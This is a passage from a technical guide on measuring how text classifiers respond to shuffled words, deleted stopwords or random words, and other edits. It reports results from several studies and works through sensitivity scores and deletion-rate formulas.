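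On such a set, accuracy starts at 100% and blind guessing gets b = 50%. Suppose that after shuffling a classifier guesses blindly on a share s of the texts and keeps its correct answer on the rest. Its accuracy is then p = 100(1 − s) + bs. Solving for s gives the word-order sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p)/(100 − b)

The numerator is the accuracy lost, and the denominator is the most a classifier can lose before it reaches chance. For SST-2, p was 84.04, so s = 15.96/50 = 0.32. For CoLA, p was 50.69, so s = 49.31/50 = 0.99. Because every text was classified correctly before shuffling, 100 − p is also the flip rate.

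| Task | Kept, single words shuffled | Kept, triples shuffled | Kept, two nouns swapped | Score (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable English? | 50.69% | 56.36% | 71.75% | 0.99 |
| RTE: does a statement follow from a passage? | 75.69% | 85.18% | 85.86% | 0.49 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.19% | 89.04% | 86.90% | 0.34 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 83.89% | 89.38% | 96.51% | 0.32 |
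| SST-2: is the opinion favourable? | 84.04% | 90.56% | 97.78% | 0.32 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 89.42% | 95.32% | 94.31% | 0.21 |

Outside CoLA, the classifiers kept at least three quarters of their correct answers when the words in one sentence were shuffled, and their average confidence fell by only about 2 points. The RTE figure is the least certain because RoBERTa's RTE set had only 144 examples, so sampling error alone could change its score by about 0.07.

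Correcting for chance matters when tasks have different numbers of labels. Pham and colleagues repeated the test on ANLI, a harder set of statement-and-passage problems with three labels, where b is 33.33. RoBERTa kept 57.74% of its correct answers, which gives s = 42.26/66.67 = 0.63. With b = 50, the same result would have given s = 0.85.

Using only the problems that RoBERTa originally answered correctly probably inflates that 0.63, however. RoBERTa's original accuracy on ANLI was only 51%. If it could solve some problems and picked labels at random for the rest, nearly half of its correct answers were right by chance, and any edit could easily change them. Testers can avoid this selection by keeping all the texts and replacing 100 with the original accuracy a, so that s = (a − p)/(a − b). A classifier that falls from 90% to 80% on a balanced two-label task then scores 10/40 = 0.25. This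 version becomes unstable when a is close to b, because the denominator is very small.

### Why CoLA fell to 50%

The CoLA classifiers labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences "unacceptable", with an average confidence of 0.95, slightly higher than on the originals. Their accuracy was 50.69%, about what random guessing would give on two balanced classes, because the scoring still used the labels of the original sentences. "Unacceptable" counted as correct for the half that had that label originally and as wrong for the other half, where the predictions had changed from "acceptable".

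The correct label for a scrambled sentence is "unacceptable". If every unacceptable sentence kept its label after shuffling, only about 1.4% of the acceptable ones kept theirs, so the classifiers labeled almost every shuffled sentence correctly. A few shuffles produced passable English. For example, "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix" became "phoenix Medea denied the poisoning", which RoBERTa labeled acceptable in one run.

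Random answers and a collapse into one label can get the same score, because both bring accuracy down to b. The tester should therefore report flip rates separately for each original label. For CoLA, the rate would be close to 0% for "unacceptable" and close to 100% for "acceptable", whereas a classifier answering at random would show about 50% for both.

### What the classifiers used instead

Swapping two nouns keeps most of a sentence's grammar but can change its meaning, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" Pham and colleagues consider this a harder test than shuffling, but the classifiers' predictions again mostly stayed the same. How serious this is depends on the task. A review usually expresses the same opinion after two of its nouns are swapped, so the 97.78% on SST-2 is unremarkable.

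QNLI is different. One passage in that set says that Phillips managed Apollo, the space programme. When given the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa still predicted, with a score of 0.99, that the passage contained the answer. This is an error, because the passage doesn't describe Apollo managing anything.

Pham and colleagues examined what the RoBERTa sentiment classifier relied on, using the 523 SST-2 sentences it labelled correctly in all five shuffles. They ran LIME, which hides random subsets of words to estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. They then looked up each sentence's most influential word in a list of positive and negative words, which included that word for 300 of the 523 sentences. The word's sentiment matched the sentence's in all 174 cases where the word was positive and in 119 of the 126 where it was negative.

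They conclude that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. In the direct count, the word gave the right label for 293 sentences, which is 56% of the 523 but only 36% of the 804 in the full test. The 60% figure seems to assume that words missing from the list would have predicted the label just as well. Word order also mattered least in those 523 sentences, so lexical cues were bound to look strong there. Still, the result is good evidence that one strong opinion word is often enough to predict the label.

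In tasks with two texts, the lexical cue is a word that both share. Transformer models such as RoBERTa contain attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on every other token. Pham and colleagues examined 2,500 QNLI examples in which the passage answered the question. In 1,453 of them, at least one head's strongest links joined matching words, such as "manage" and "managed", both before and after they shuffled the question. Across these examples, only 15 of the 144 heads in RoBERTa's base version did this.

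To test whether the classifier needs these word-matching heads, they switched off all 15. Accuracy on 5,000 examples that the classifier had got right fell from 100% to 75.54%. Switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 96.96%. Word matching therefore contributed a lot to the classifier's answers, and it works the same in any word order.

Sensitivity to order turned out to be easy to increase. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on each task as usual. The sensitivity scores rose to between 1.5 and 2 times their former values, from 0.31 to 0.46 on SST-2 and from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE. (The paper prints these as increases of "+148%" to "+194%", but the percentages are the new scores divided by the old ones.)

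Accuracy on the ordinary texts barely changed. Over five runs, it fell by 0.28 points on SST-2 and rose by about 0.1 on QQP, MRPC and QNLI. The largest average gain, one point on RTE, is about three of 277 examples. So two classifiers can have nearly equal accuracy even when one is twice as sensitive to word order as the other.

### Ignoring word order and failing to detect its loss

A classifier may give a shuffled text the same label as the original because it does not detect the change in word order, or because it has no label that would reflect the change. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "positive" and "negative" must assign one of them to any text.

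Taware and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They tested four classifiers on SST-2 and TREC-6, a dataset of questions sorted into six types, such as questions about people or places. Two were small neural networks trained from scratch, a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short phrases, and an LSTM, which processes a text word by word. The other two, ULMFiT and a large version of BERT, had been pretrained on large amounts of text. The researchers first shuffled the words in the test texts that had been classified correctly and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They then retrained the classifiers with an additional class of shuffled training sentences and counted how many shuffled test sentences each classifier assigned to that class.

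| Classifier | SST-2: prediction kept | SST-2: shuffle recognised | TREC-6: prediction kept | TREC-6: shuffle recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 93.29% | 61.28% | 85.84% | 72.23% |
| LSTM | 92.20% | 33.06% | 94.18% | 28.43% |
| ULMFiT | 83.42% | 97.77% | 71.18% | 91.91% |
| BERT | 83.02% | 97.96% | 66.52% | 94.59% |

BERT kept 83% of its SST-2 predictions on shuffled text, close to the 84% that Pham and colleagues found. When it was trained with an extra class for shuffled sentences, it recognised about 98% of them, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 92%. So BERT could detect the disorder but had not used word order much to judge opinions. The LSTM recognised only a third of the shuffled reviews, so it is more plausible that it could not detect the disorder, although the training set was small and a larger one might have helped.

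The extra class worked only if it contained shuffled text. Taware and colleagues also tried a class of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, like the "none of the above" class that chatbots often have. With that class, BERT still kept 84% of its predictions when the reviews were shuffled.

The TREC-6 figures should be read with more caution. After the Wikipedia class was added, the share of predictions that stayed the same on shuffled questions rose from 67% to 87% for BERT and fell from 94% to 73% for the LSTM. With fewer than 500 test questions per classifier, sampling error explains only a couple of points of these changes. The extra class or the retraining must account for most of the rest, so a tester should train a classifier several times before attributing a score to its design.

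Other work shows that pretrained models do use word order when their task requires it. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa on their pretraining task, filling in a hidden word, in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. Shuffling all the words of a sentence removed 91% to 98% of the models' accuracy. In English, the multilingual RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 0.6%.

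Milder shuffles reduce accuracy less. Swapping only content words, such as nouns and verbs, moved about 16% of the words in the English sentences and lowered the same model's accuracy to 16.6%. Swapping words with others that depend on them grammatically, such as a verb with its object, moved 46% of the words and lowered accuracy to 7.9%. The second edit moved more words, so the comparison doesn't prove that grammatical links matter more.

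Accuracy on Russian fell by about 96% under a full shuffle, even though Russian marks the roles of nouns by their endings and allows fairly free word order. The endings evidently didn't make up for the lost order in these models. Feldman and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, and warn that the results may not predict how classifiers built on them behave. The contrast with the GLUE results supports that warning, since models from the same families can fail almost completely at one task on shuffled text and lose only a sixth of their correct answers at another.

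Newer language models show a similar pattern internally. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how pairs of models represent the same sentences. Agreement averaged 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the original words in scrambled order. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network. These models clearly encode word order, though a classifier built on them may not use it.

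### Training on shuffled text

When text is shuffled only at test time, some of a classifier's loss in accuracy may occur because shuffled text is unlike its training data. Hessel and Schofield removed this difference by fine-tuning BERT on shuffled text too, with a new shuffle on every pass through the training data, so that the classifier could learn to do as well as possible without word order.

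Its accuracy was 86.7% on SST-2 and 86.2% on QNLI, against 92.6% and 90.6% for BERT trained and tested on normal text. On the general form of the sensitivity score, with chance at 50%, those losses come to 0.14 and 0.11. Pham and colleagues, whose classifiers were not trained on shuffled text, found scores of 0.32 and 0.21. The experiments differ in other ways, but it seems likely that a good part of the loss in the usual shuffling test comes from unfamiliar input.

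Shuffling only the test texts shows how a particular classifier reacts to losing word order. Shuffling the training texts as well shows how much of the task can be done without word order, even if the classifier in use relies on it. A tester auditing a finished classifier needs the test-only shuffle, and shuffling both sets gives a useful reference if training data are available.

Shuffled BERT also did better than averaging fixed word vectors, an older method that reached 80.0% on SST-2 and 72.1% on QNLI. So beyond adding up separate words, it could still learn that certain words mean something different when they appear together, whatever their order.

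The size of the loss depended on the task. On CoLA, the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 100 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance, fell from 50.7 to 14.3. On GLUE's diagnostic sentences, it fell from 31.7 to −4.3 for double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", and from 61.8 to 46.1 for words such as "all" and "some".

Hessel and Schofield tested shuffling because libraries and hospitals are sometimes allowed to release word counts but not full texts. A classifier that works on shuffled words can use those counts. Shuffling lowered the score by less than one point on offensive posts and raised accuracy from 30.1% to 34.3% on medical transcripts.

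Truncation may explain that rise. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and the transcripts averaged 578. If the software shuffles a long text before truncating it, the classifier receives words from the end that would otherwise be cut. Truncating each text to the classifier's limit before shuffling rules this out.

Classifiers built on newer models can also do well on unordered words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, where chance is 20%. The best reached 97.1% accuracy. Removing punctuation, formatting and other special characters from the training and test texts lowered this to 95.1%, and then shuffling the words lowered it to 88.9%. Since the shuffled texts had also lost their special characters, the fair baseline is 95.1%. Shuffling removed 6.2 of the 75.1 percentage points above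 chance, a score of about 0.08.

Shuffling the letters instead brought accuracy down to 39.1%, so the information that distinguished the chatbots was in the words. The chatbots differ even in how often they use "the" and "of". A simple linear classifier that counted single words and word pairs reached 85.5%, which fits the result for shuffled words. Relying heavily on word choice is hardly a defect for this task, since word choice is much of what distinguishes authors' styles.

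### Tasks in which order carries the answer

Word order often repeats information that the words already convey. A reader given "drank", "cat" and "milk" can guess who drank what, but can't tell from "thanked", "Mary" and "John" who thanked whom. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) uses this redundancy to explain the effect of shuffling. It estimates how much information a scrambled sentence still contains about the original, and finds that language models have trouble with scrambled sentences that contain little. The size of the effect varied by task, and on SST-2 word order didn't matter.

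Abdou and colleagues looked for tasks with less redundancy. One type involves working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the topic equally well, so the reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which in English depends on word order.

RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled words scored only 3.3 points lower on average than ordinary RoBERTa on GLUE without CoLA. On tasks that require closer attention to context, including pronoun problems and reading comprehension, it scored 8.1 points lower. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun problems, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. That 7.2-point loss is more than half of the 12.9 points by which the ordinary model beat chance. WinoGrande's creators had filtered out examples that simple word associations could solve, which probably explains part of the difference.

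A low sensitivity score on a test set full of obvious examples is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles texts in which word order decides the label. Testers can add a few such texts by hand, in pairs like the toy review and its favourable reordering, "The film was not bad, it was good". A classifier that ignores order can't tell the two texts in such a pair apart.

### Shuffled reasoning in current models

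Chatbots that solve hard problems typically write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected such chains from three language models, edited them and returned each one to the model that had written it. The prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, so the model had to finish it at once. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with ten chains per problem, the results were:

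| Chain of reasoning | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| All words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| All subword tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Words replaced by random words | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| No chain | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Shuffling all the words did not hurt two of the three models, but shuffling the tokens made all three fail almost completely. This difference is a strong reason not to treat a token shuffle as a test of word order.

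The experiment tests whether a model can extract an answer from existing reasoning, which is a different task from classification. The answer usually appears somewhere in the chain, and a number is still readable after the text around it is shuffled. When Chen and colleagues masked only the correct answer in GPT-OSS's unshuffled chains, accuracy fell by 18 points, and masking all the digits brought it to zero. If a model still answers correctly after shuffling, that doesn't mean it could have worked out the solution from scrambled steps.

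It also didn't extend to other kinds of problem. On programming tasks, shuffling all the words reduced OLMo's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 27.2%. Shuffling words only within each line left DeepSeek at 65.7%, so how far words move can matter a great deal. A tester who shuffles long texts should state whether words moved within sentences or across the whole text.

The prompt also affects the score. Without any chain, DeepSeek scored 0% on the mathematics problems if it had to answer at once, but 46% if it could write freely first, because it then solved many of them from scratch. Similarly, a language model used as a classifier could put the shuffled sentence back in order if it may write before choosing a label. The test would then partly measure how well the model unscrambles text.

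## Removing stopwords and random words

Unlike shuffling, deletion removes some of the words and leaves the rest in order. Stopword removal is easier to misread than random deletion because the name suggests that the removed words don't matter.

### How a word gets onto a stopword list

Stopword lists come from search engines. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026) traces them to the late 1950s, when Hans Peter Luhn of IBM proposed that words of middling frequency best distinguish documents. Dropping the most common words also made a search index 30% to 50% smaller. Neither reason concerned classifier accuracy, and search engines have since largely given up long lists.

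People who make stopword lists typically start from word counts and then edit by hand. Comments in Snowball's list explain some of these edits. The list leaves out "will", "can", "may", "must" and "might" because each has another meaning, as in "He made a will". It also leaves out "us" because "US" is a country, though a comment adds that removing lower-case "us" from a text is usually safe.

Nothman and colleagues found that scikit-learn's stopword list was copied from a research group in Glasgow, and they could find no documentation of how that group built it. The contributor who added it to scikit-learn in 2010 left it switched off by default because it didn't improve accuracy in text classification. The list contained the word "computer" until 2011. The 52 lists that Nothman and colleagues compared contain 2,066 different words in total. Of these, 807 occur on only one list and 64 occur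 on more than 80% of the lists.

### Question words and negations

Two named lists show what a tester may be deleting. The scikit-learn column comes from version 0.18 of scikit-learn's *stop_words.py*.

| Kind of word | Snowball | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question words | what, which, who, whom, when, where, why, how | the same eight, and whose |
| Negations | no, nor, not, cannot, and contractions such as isn't and won't | no, nor, not, cannot, never, none, nobody, nothing, neither |
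| Amounts | few, more, most, some, all | the same except "all" has company in many, much, less, least and numbers such as ten |
| Words with obvious content | hardly any | fire, bill, cry, serious, system, name, describe |

Removing the stopwords on the Snowball list turns "Where did Mozart die?", "When did Mozart die?" and "How did Mozart die?" into "Mozart die". A classifier that sorts questions by answer type should label them place, date and description, but it now receives the same text for all three, so it must get at least two wrong. The same edit would probably not harm a classifier that only has to recognise questions about music.

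Contractions cause a less visible problem. The stopword list in scikit-learn includes "not", but the library's standard tokenizer splits "wasn't" at the apostrophe and drops the single letter, leaving "wasn", which isn't on the list. "The film was not good" therefore becomes "film good", while "The film wasn't good" becomes "film wasn good", which keeps part of the negation even though the original sentences mean the same thing. Reading twenty edited texts before running the test will catch most of these errors, and a report should name the list and its version.

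### Lost information and unfamiliar text

As with shuffling, accuracy can drop because the text has lost information or just because it no longer resembles the training data. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that helps separate these causes. The classifiers they tested are dated, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison works for any classifier that a tester can retrain.

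They prepared each dataset in three versions. The raw version was untouched. For the cleaned version they expanded contractions, changed capitals to lower case, and removed punctuation and single characters. For the third version they also removed stopwords, though they don't name the list they used. They then trained and tested classifiers on different combinations. These are BERT's accuracies on TREC-6 (six types of question), SST-2 (film-review sentences) and BBC News (five topics):

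| Training text | Test text | TREC-6 | SST-2 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 97.24% | 91.11% | 98.02% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 96.16% | 90.62% | 97.66% |
| Without stopwords | Without stopwords | 85.64% | 84.11% | 97.66% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 93.00% | 90.01% | 94.97% |
| Raw | Without stopwords | 48.80% | 81.79% | 92.94% |
| Without stopwords | Raw | 55.20% | 86.82% | 97.98% |

Without retraining, removing stopwords from the test text lowers the TREC-6 classifier's accuracy from 97.24% to 48.80%, a loss of 48.4 points. Retraining on text without stopwords raises accuracy to 85.64%. The remaining loss of 11.6 points is an estimate of the information lost with the stopwords. The other 36.8 points come from the mismatch between the training text and the test text.

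On SST-2 the proportions are reversed. Of the 9.3 points lost, 7.0 remain lost after retraining and only 2.3 come from the mismatch. Stopword removal deleted 52% of the words in the cleaned TREC-6 questions and 42% of those in the SST-2 sentences, so the share of words removed can't explain much of this difference. But it left about three words per question, compared with nearly ten per review sentence.

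Some of these losses come from cleaning the text rather than removing stopwords. Cleaning alone lowered the raw-trained classifier's score on TREC-6 by 4.2 points, perhaps because this version of BERT distinguishes capitals from lower case. On BBC News, cleaning accounts for 3.1 of the 5.1 points lost. To measure the effect of stopwords, a tester would therefore need to delete only the stopwords and keep the punctuation and capitals.

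The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that a mismatch between training and test text can by itself greatly reduce accuracy. When BERT was trained on questions without stopwords, putting the stopwords back at test time lowered its accuracy from 85.64% to 55.20%, even though the full questions contain more information. Miyajiwala and colleagues describe BERT as little affected by added words, which fits their other datasets but not this one. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the drop, since their two sets of results for BERT on raw text differ by at most 0.4 points.

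The mismatch also changed which classifier scored higher. An LSTM trained on raw questions reached 86.36% on raw test questions, well below BERT. When stopwords were removed from the test questions only, the LSTM scored 69.16% and BERT 48.80%. After both were retrained without stopwords, BERT led again, with 85.64% against 73.00%. The LSTM looks much more robust when only the test questions change, but BERT made better use of the remaining words after training on them.

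A classifier trained on full questions can learn that "who" signals a person without learning that "invented" often does too. Its accuracy then collapses without "who" partly because it depended on that word, so the mismatch is not only an artefact of the test. Retraining lets the classifier learn the substitute, so the retrained accuracy hides the original dependence. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object to retraining in general because it takes a lot of computation, measures a different model from the one in use, and can make important words look unimportant when the data is redundant. The test-only figure does describe the finished classifier, but it includes the classifier's reaction to strange input.

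Classifiers can react erratically to text with many words removed. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) repeatedly masked important words and found that the resulting texts produced internal vectors unlike any from training. Otherwise comparable classifiers got very different scores on the test. A large drop after heavy deletion is therefore weak evidence about any particular word until the tester compares it with a different deletion of the same size.

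### Deleting the same number of other words

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, trained language models to identify the author or genre of a passage of 20 to 50 words, choosing among 27 authors or five genres. They then edited passages from novels that the models had not seen in training. One edit replaced every stopword with a marker, another shuffled the words, and others removed capitals, punctuation or proper names.

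Masking stopwords and shuffling hurt all the language models most, and the effects were clearest in the larger ones. Shuffling made Flan-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, less accurate than a simple bag-of-words classifier. Taken alone, the stopword result seems to confirm an old idea in authorship studies, that writers can be identified by their use of small words such as "upon".

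As a control, Hicke and Mimno masked randomly chosen words in each passage, matching the number of stopwords it contained. Accuracy was even lower than when stopwords were masked, by about 8% for Meta's Llama-3 8B and about 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL. Stopwords did carry information about style, but no more than other words did. Masking them had lowered accuracy so much largely because there are so many of them. They make up 11 of the 24 words in an example sentence from *Oliver Twist*.

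A second test supports the same conclusion. Hicke and Mimno masked one class of stopwords at a time, such as prepositions or pronouns. When the task was to identify the author, accuracy fell as the number of masked words rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 for both large models. Pronouns were a partial exception, because masking them reduced Flan-T5 XL's accuracy more than masking any other class.

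Memorisation may explain the 8% gap for Llama-3. Without any extra training, that model could name the author of a third of the passages, so it had probably memorised many of the novels. Rare words are good clues to a memorised passage, and the random control masks more of them. Flan-T5 XL recognised almost none of the passages, and the control made hardly any difference to its results.

The control also has a weakness, because Hicke and Mimno describe masking random words without excluding stopwords. If nearly half of a passage is stopwords, nearly half of the random picks will be too, so the comparison understates how much more the classifier depends on the other words. Drawing the control words only from the non-stopwords would be a sharper test, but short texts may not have enough of them. The toy review "The film was not good, it was bad" has five stopwords on the Snowball list and only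 three other words. The tester could instead compare deleting three random stopwords with deleting the three other words.

Even the simpler control is enough to distinguish the two toy classifiers. Deleting the review's five stopwords doesn't change the adding classifier's score, while deleting five random words changes it by 1.7 points on average. The negation classifier's score changes by 4 points when the stopwords are deleted, almost as much as the average of 4.5 for five random words. Neither classifier changes its label when the stopwords are deleted, so a tester who recorded only label changes would have missed this difference.

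### Deletion makes new phrases

Removing a word also brings its neighbours together. Dickinson studied this effect in US Supreme Court opinions, using a classifier that counts single words and phrases of up to two or three words. In one task the classifier predicted whether a decision was liberal or conservative, and in the other whether it rested on constitutional law. Dickinson deleted the words on three common stopword lists, retrained the classifier each time, and tested it on at least 700 held-out opinions.

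Dickinson ran twelve tests, combining three stopword lists, two tasks and two maximum phrase lengths. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses, was lower with stopwords removed in all twelve, by 0.0013 to 0.0168. But each confidence interval includes zero, and the tests share most of their words and opinions, so they are far from independent. The results give no reason to remove stopwords from such texts, but they don't establish that removal does harm. Dickinson retrained the classifier for each test, so unfamiliar text can't explain the losses, and the results don't show how a classifier trained on complete opinions would react to stopword removal.

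Deleting stopwords can both help and harm a classifier. A classifier that counts phrases of at most three words can't count "keep and bear arms", but it can count "keep bear arms" once "and" is removed. However, removing both "and" and "or" makes the names of two different constitutional provisions identical, the Privileges and Immunities Clause and the Privileges or Immunities Clause.

Dickinson also deleted each of about 18,500 words separately. On the liberal-or-conservative task, removing "and" raised F1 by 0.0019 and removing "or" lowered it by 0.0019, although the two words are similar in grammar and frequency. Both changes are only about twice the typical measurement error, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

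The effects of deleting words separately also didn't sum to the effect of deleting them together. On that task, Dickinson picked the 78 words whose removal had seemed most useful. Their separate gains summed to 0.1066, but removing all 78 at once gained 0.0083 on the same data and 0.0023 on new opinions. The separate deletions had changed 2,890 classifications in only 330 opinions, because the same borderline cases kept switching. Adding up the effects of separate deletions counts such cases repeatedly.

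Deleting words joins the words on either side, which can reverse the meaning. If deletion removes "good, it was" from the toy review, the rest reads "The film was not bad", and the negation classifier labels it positive. The new phrase "not bad" causes this flip, and the loss of "good" has little to do with it. Replacing each deleted word with a marker, as Hicke and Mimno did, keeps the remaining words from forming new phrases. The marker is new to most classifiers, though, so it is worth running both versions. If they agree, new phrases are probably not causing the result.

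### What a curve over several deletion rates can reveal

Random deletion needs no list of words. It usually removes each word independently with the same probability q, the deletion rate. If a prediction depends on a single word, such as "awful", deletion removes that word with probability q.

Now suppose the review contains m interchangeable cues, such as "awful", "boring" and "waste", any one of which is enough to keep the prediction. It loses its support only if all of them disappear. Because the deletions are independent, their probabilities multiply:

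P(all m cues lost) = q × q × … × q = qᵐ

In the opposite case, a prediction needs several words at once. For example, the negation classifier needs both "not" and "good" to recognise "not good". If a prediction needs m words, they all survive with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, so at least one is lost with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

| Deletion rate | One cue lost | Both of two interchangeable cues lost | All of three lost | At least one of two required words lost |
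|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51.2% | 96% |

Removing all the cues doesn't always flip the label. The toy adding classifier outputs "negative" when no cues remain, so negative reviews keep their label. If a share c of the texts flips once the cues are gone, the flip rate is c × qᵐ. The tester doesn't know c, but it cancels in the ratio of two flip rates, so doubling q multiplies the flip rate by 2ᵐ.

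Suppose two classifiers both have c = 50%, but classifier A depends on one cue per text and classifier B has two interchangeable cues. At deletion rates of 20% and 40%, A's flip rates are 10% and 20%, and B's are 2% and 8%. When the deletion rate doubles, A's flip rate doubles, which suggests m = 1, and B's quadruples, which suggests m = 2. At a deletion rate of 80%, the flip rates are 40% for A and 32% for B, so a tester who tried only that rate would think the classifiers were nearly the same.

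Real test sets mix texts with different amounts of redundancy. If half of the texts have one cue, half have three, and a text flips whenever it loses all its cues, the flip rate is 10.4% at q = 20% and 23.2% at q = 40%. This 2.2-fold increase is close to the doubling expected if every text had a single cue. The fragile, single-cue texts account for most flips at low deletion rates, and the redundant texts add a noticeable share only as deletion gets heavier. Sorting texts by how often they flip at a low deletion rate helps to find the fragile ones.

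A steepening curve is only weak evidence of redundancy, because it can have other causes. Heavy deletion makes text increasingly unfamiliar, which may cause flips unrelated to the cues. A classifier that adds up many weak pieces of evidence may also keep its label through many deletions and then flip. The tester can check for redundancy by deleting the suspected cues directly. The case for interchangeable cues is much stronger if removing "awful" alone changes nothing, but removing "awful", "boring" and "waste" together flips the label, and removing three other words does not.

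The formula also assumes that each word is deleted independently, but some programs remove a fixed number of words. If a program deletes exactly two words from a ten-word text, the chance that it deletes both of two cues is 2/10 × 1/9, or 2.2%, compared with 4% for independent deletion at 20%. The difference is small in long texts but can distort the curve for short ones.

Length also matters because a 50-word complaint is more likely to repeat its point than a six-word one. Deleting 40% of the words at random removes all the evidence in 40% of versions of a text with one cue, but in only about 1% of versions of a text with five. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer texts usually tolerate higher deletion rates without losing accuracy. Its method uses deletion to protect a classifier, by classifying many copies of a text with words randomly deleted and taking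 the most common answer. The deletion rate depends on the text's length. A test should report flip rates for short and long texts separately, or a dataset of long documents will make a classifier look more robust than it is.

### Classifiers trained on text with missing words

How a classifier reacts to deletion also depends on whether it was trained on text with missing words. Wei and Zou's EDA method adds sentences with randomly deleted words to the training data. They recommend deleting 5% of the words for training sets of up to 2,000 examples and 10% for larger ones. A classifier trained this way should be less sensitive to deletion, at least at similar rates, because it has learned to give the usual label when a few words are missing. Wei and Zou measured accuracy on ordinary sentences, so they didn't test this directly.

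TREC was one of their five tasks. For a large training set, they recommend adding four copies of each sentence, each made with one of four edits picked at random. The 5,452 training questions in TREC-6 would then yield about 5,450 copies with random deletions. At a deletion rate of 10%, about 545 of these would lack their question word, if every question has one. Some would still be easy to label from the remaining words. Others would be like "did Mozart die?" with the label "location", and training on these rewards guessing from weaker evidence.

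Deletion rates vary a lot between tools. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a large collection of text edits, deletes 25% of words by default and includes a warning that this is likely to change the meaning. The warning is consistent with the judgements that Moradi and Samwald collected. Training a classifier with 5% deletion does little to prepare it for 25%.

Much higher rates can be useful when the aim is to weaken particular cues. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, started with labels assigned by keyword, so that any text containing "happy", for example, counted as positive. A classifier trained on those labels tends to learn the keyword and little else, and becomes confident even where the label is wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore deleted random words from the training texts. They wanted all nₛ keywords to disappear while at least one of n꜀ other informative words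 survived, which happens with probability

q^(nₛ) × (1 − q^(n꜀))

For news items with one keyword and 27 other informative words, the chance of deleting the keyword while keeping at least one other informative word peaks at 85%, at a deletion rate of about 88%. Training BERT on texts with most of their words deleted made its confidence a much better guide to which labels were correct. On the news dataset, using that confidence to choose training examples worked almost as well as choosing them with the true labels.

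Madsen and colleagues went further by including masked text in training. They left half of each training batch intact and masked words in the other half, at a rate between 0% and 100% chosen for each text. Standard pretraining of such models masks only about 12% or 15% of tokens, and later training may remove the model's ability to handle even that much masking. After the modified training, a tester can mask words in the classifier's input without retraining it, and with much less concern that the masked text is unlike the training data.

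A classifier with half the flip rate of another under 10% deletion may use more of each text, or it may have been trained on thousands of sentences with missing words. Testing at deletion rates well above those used in training helps tell these explanations apart, because a benefit that comes only from such training should shrink as the deletions become heavier than any in the training data.

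## Adding typos and replacing words with synonyms

Adding typos and replacing words with synonyms are meant to preserve a text's meaning, so a changed prediction is treated as a fault in the classifier. Typos test how far the classifier depends on exact spelling, and synonyms test how far it depends on particular words.

Both tests are easier to interpret beside a deletion of the same word. In the toy review, "The film was not good, it was bad", the adding classifier scores the original −1 and the version without "bad" +2. Replacing "bad" with "poor" gives +1. The share of the word's effect that survives the edit is therefore:

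(score without the word − score with the edited word)/(score without the word − original score) = (2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)) = 1/3

Misspelling "bad" as "bda" gives +2 again, so none of the word's effect remains. If a classifier treated "poor" and "bad" as equally negative, replacing "bad" with "poor" would give a ratio of 1. The ratio is unstable when deleting the word hardly changes the score, so a tester should average the numerator and denominator separately over many texts before dividing.

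### How to make a typo

Moradi and Samwald used seven edits to characters, each applied to a randomly chosen word:

| Edit | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | adds a random letter | first → firsdt |
| Deletion | drops a letter | discovered → discovred |
| Neighbouring key | replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard | Minister → Monister |
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring letters | language → lnaguage |
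| Repetition | doubles a letter | hearts → heartts |
| Common misspelling | takes a real misspelling from a Wikipedia list | fluorescent → florescent |
| Letter case | switches capitals and small letters | octopus → OCTOPUS |

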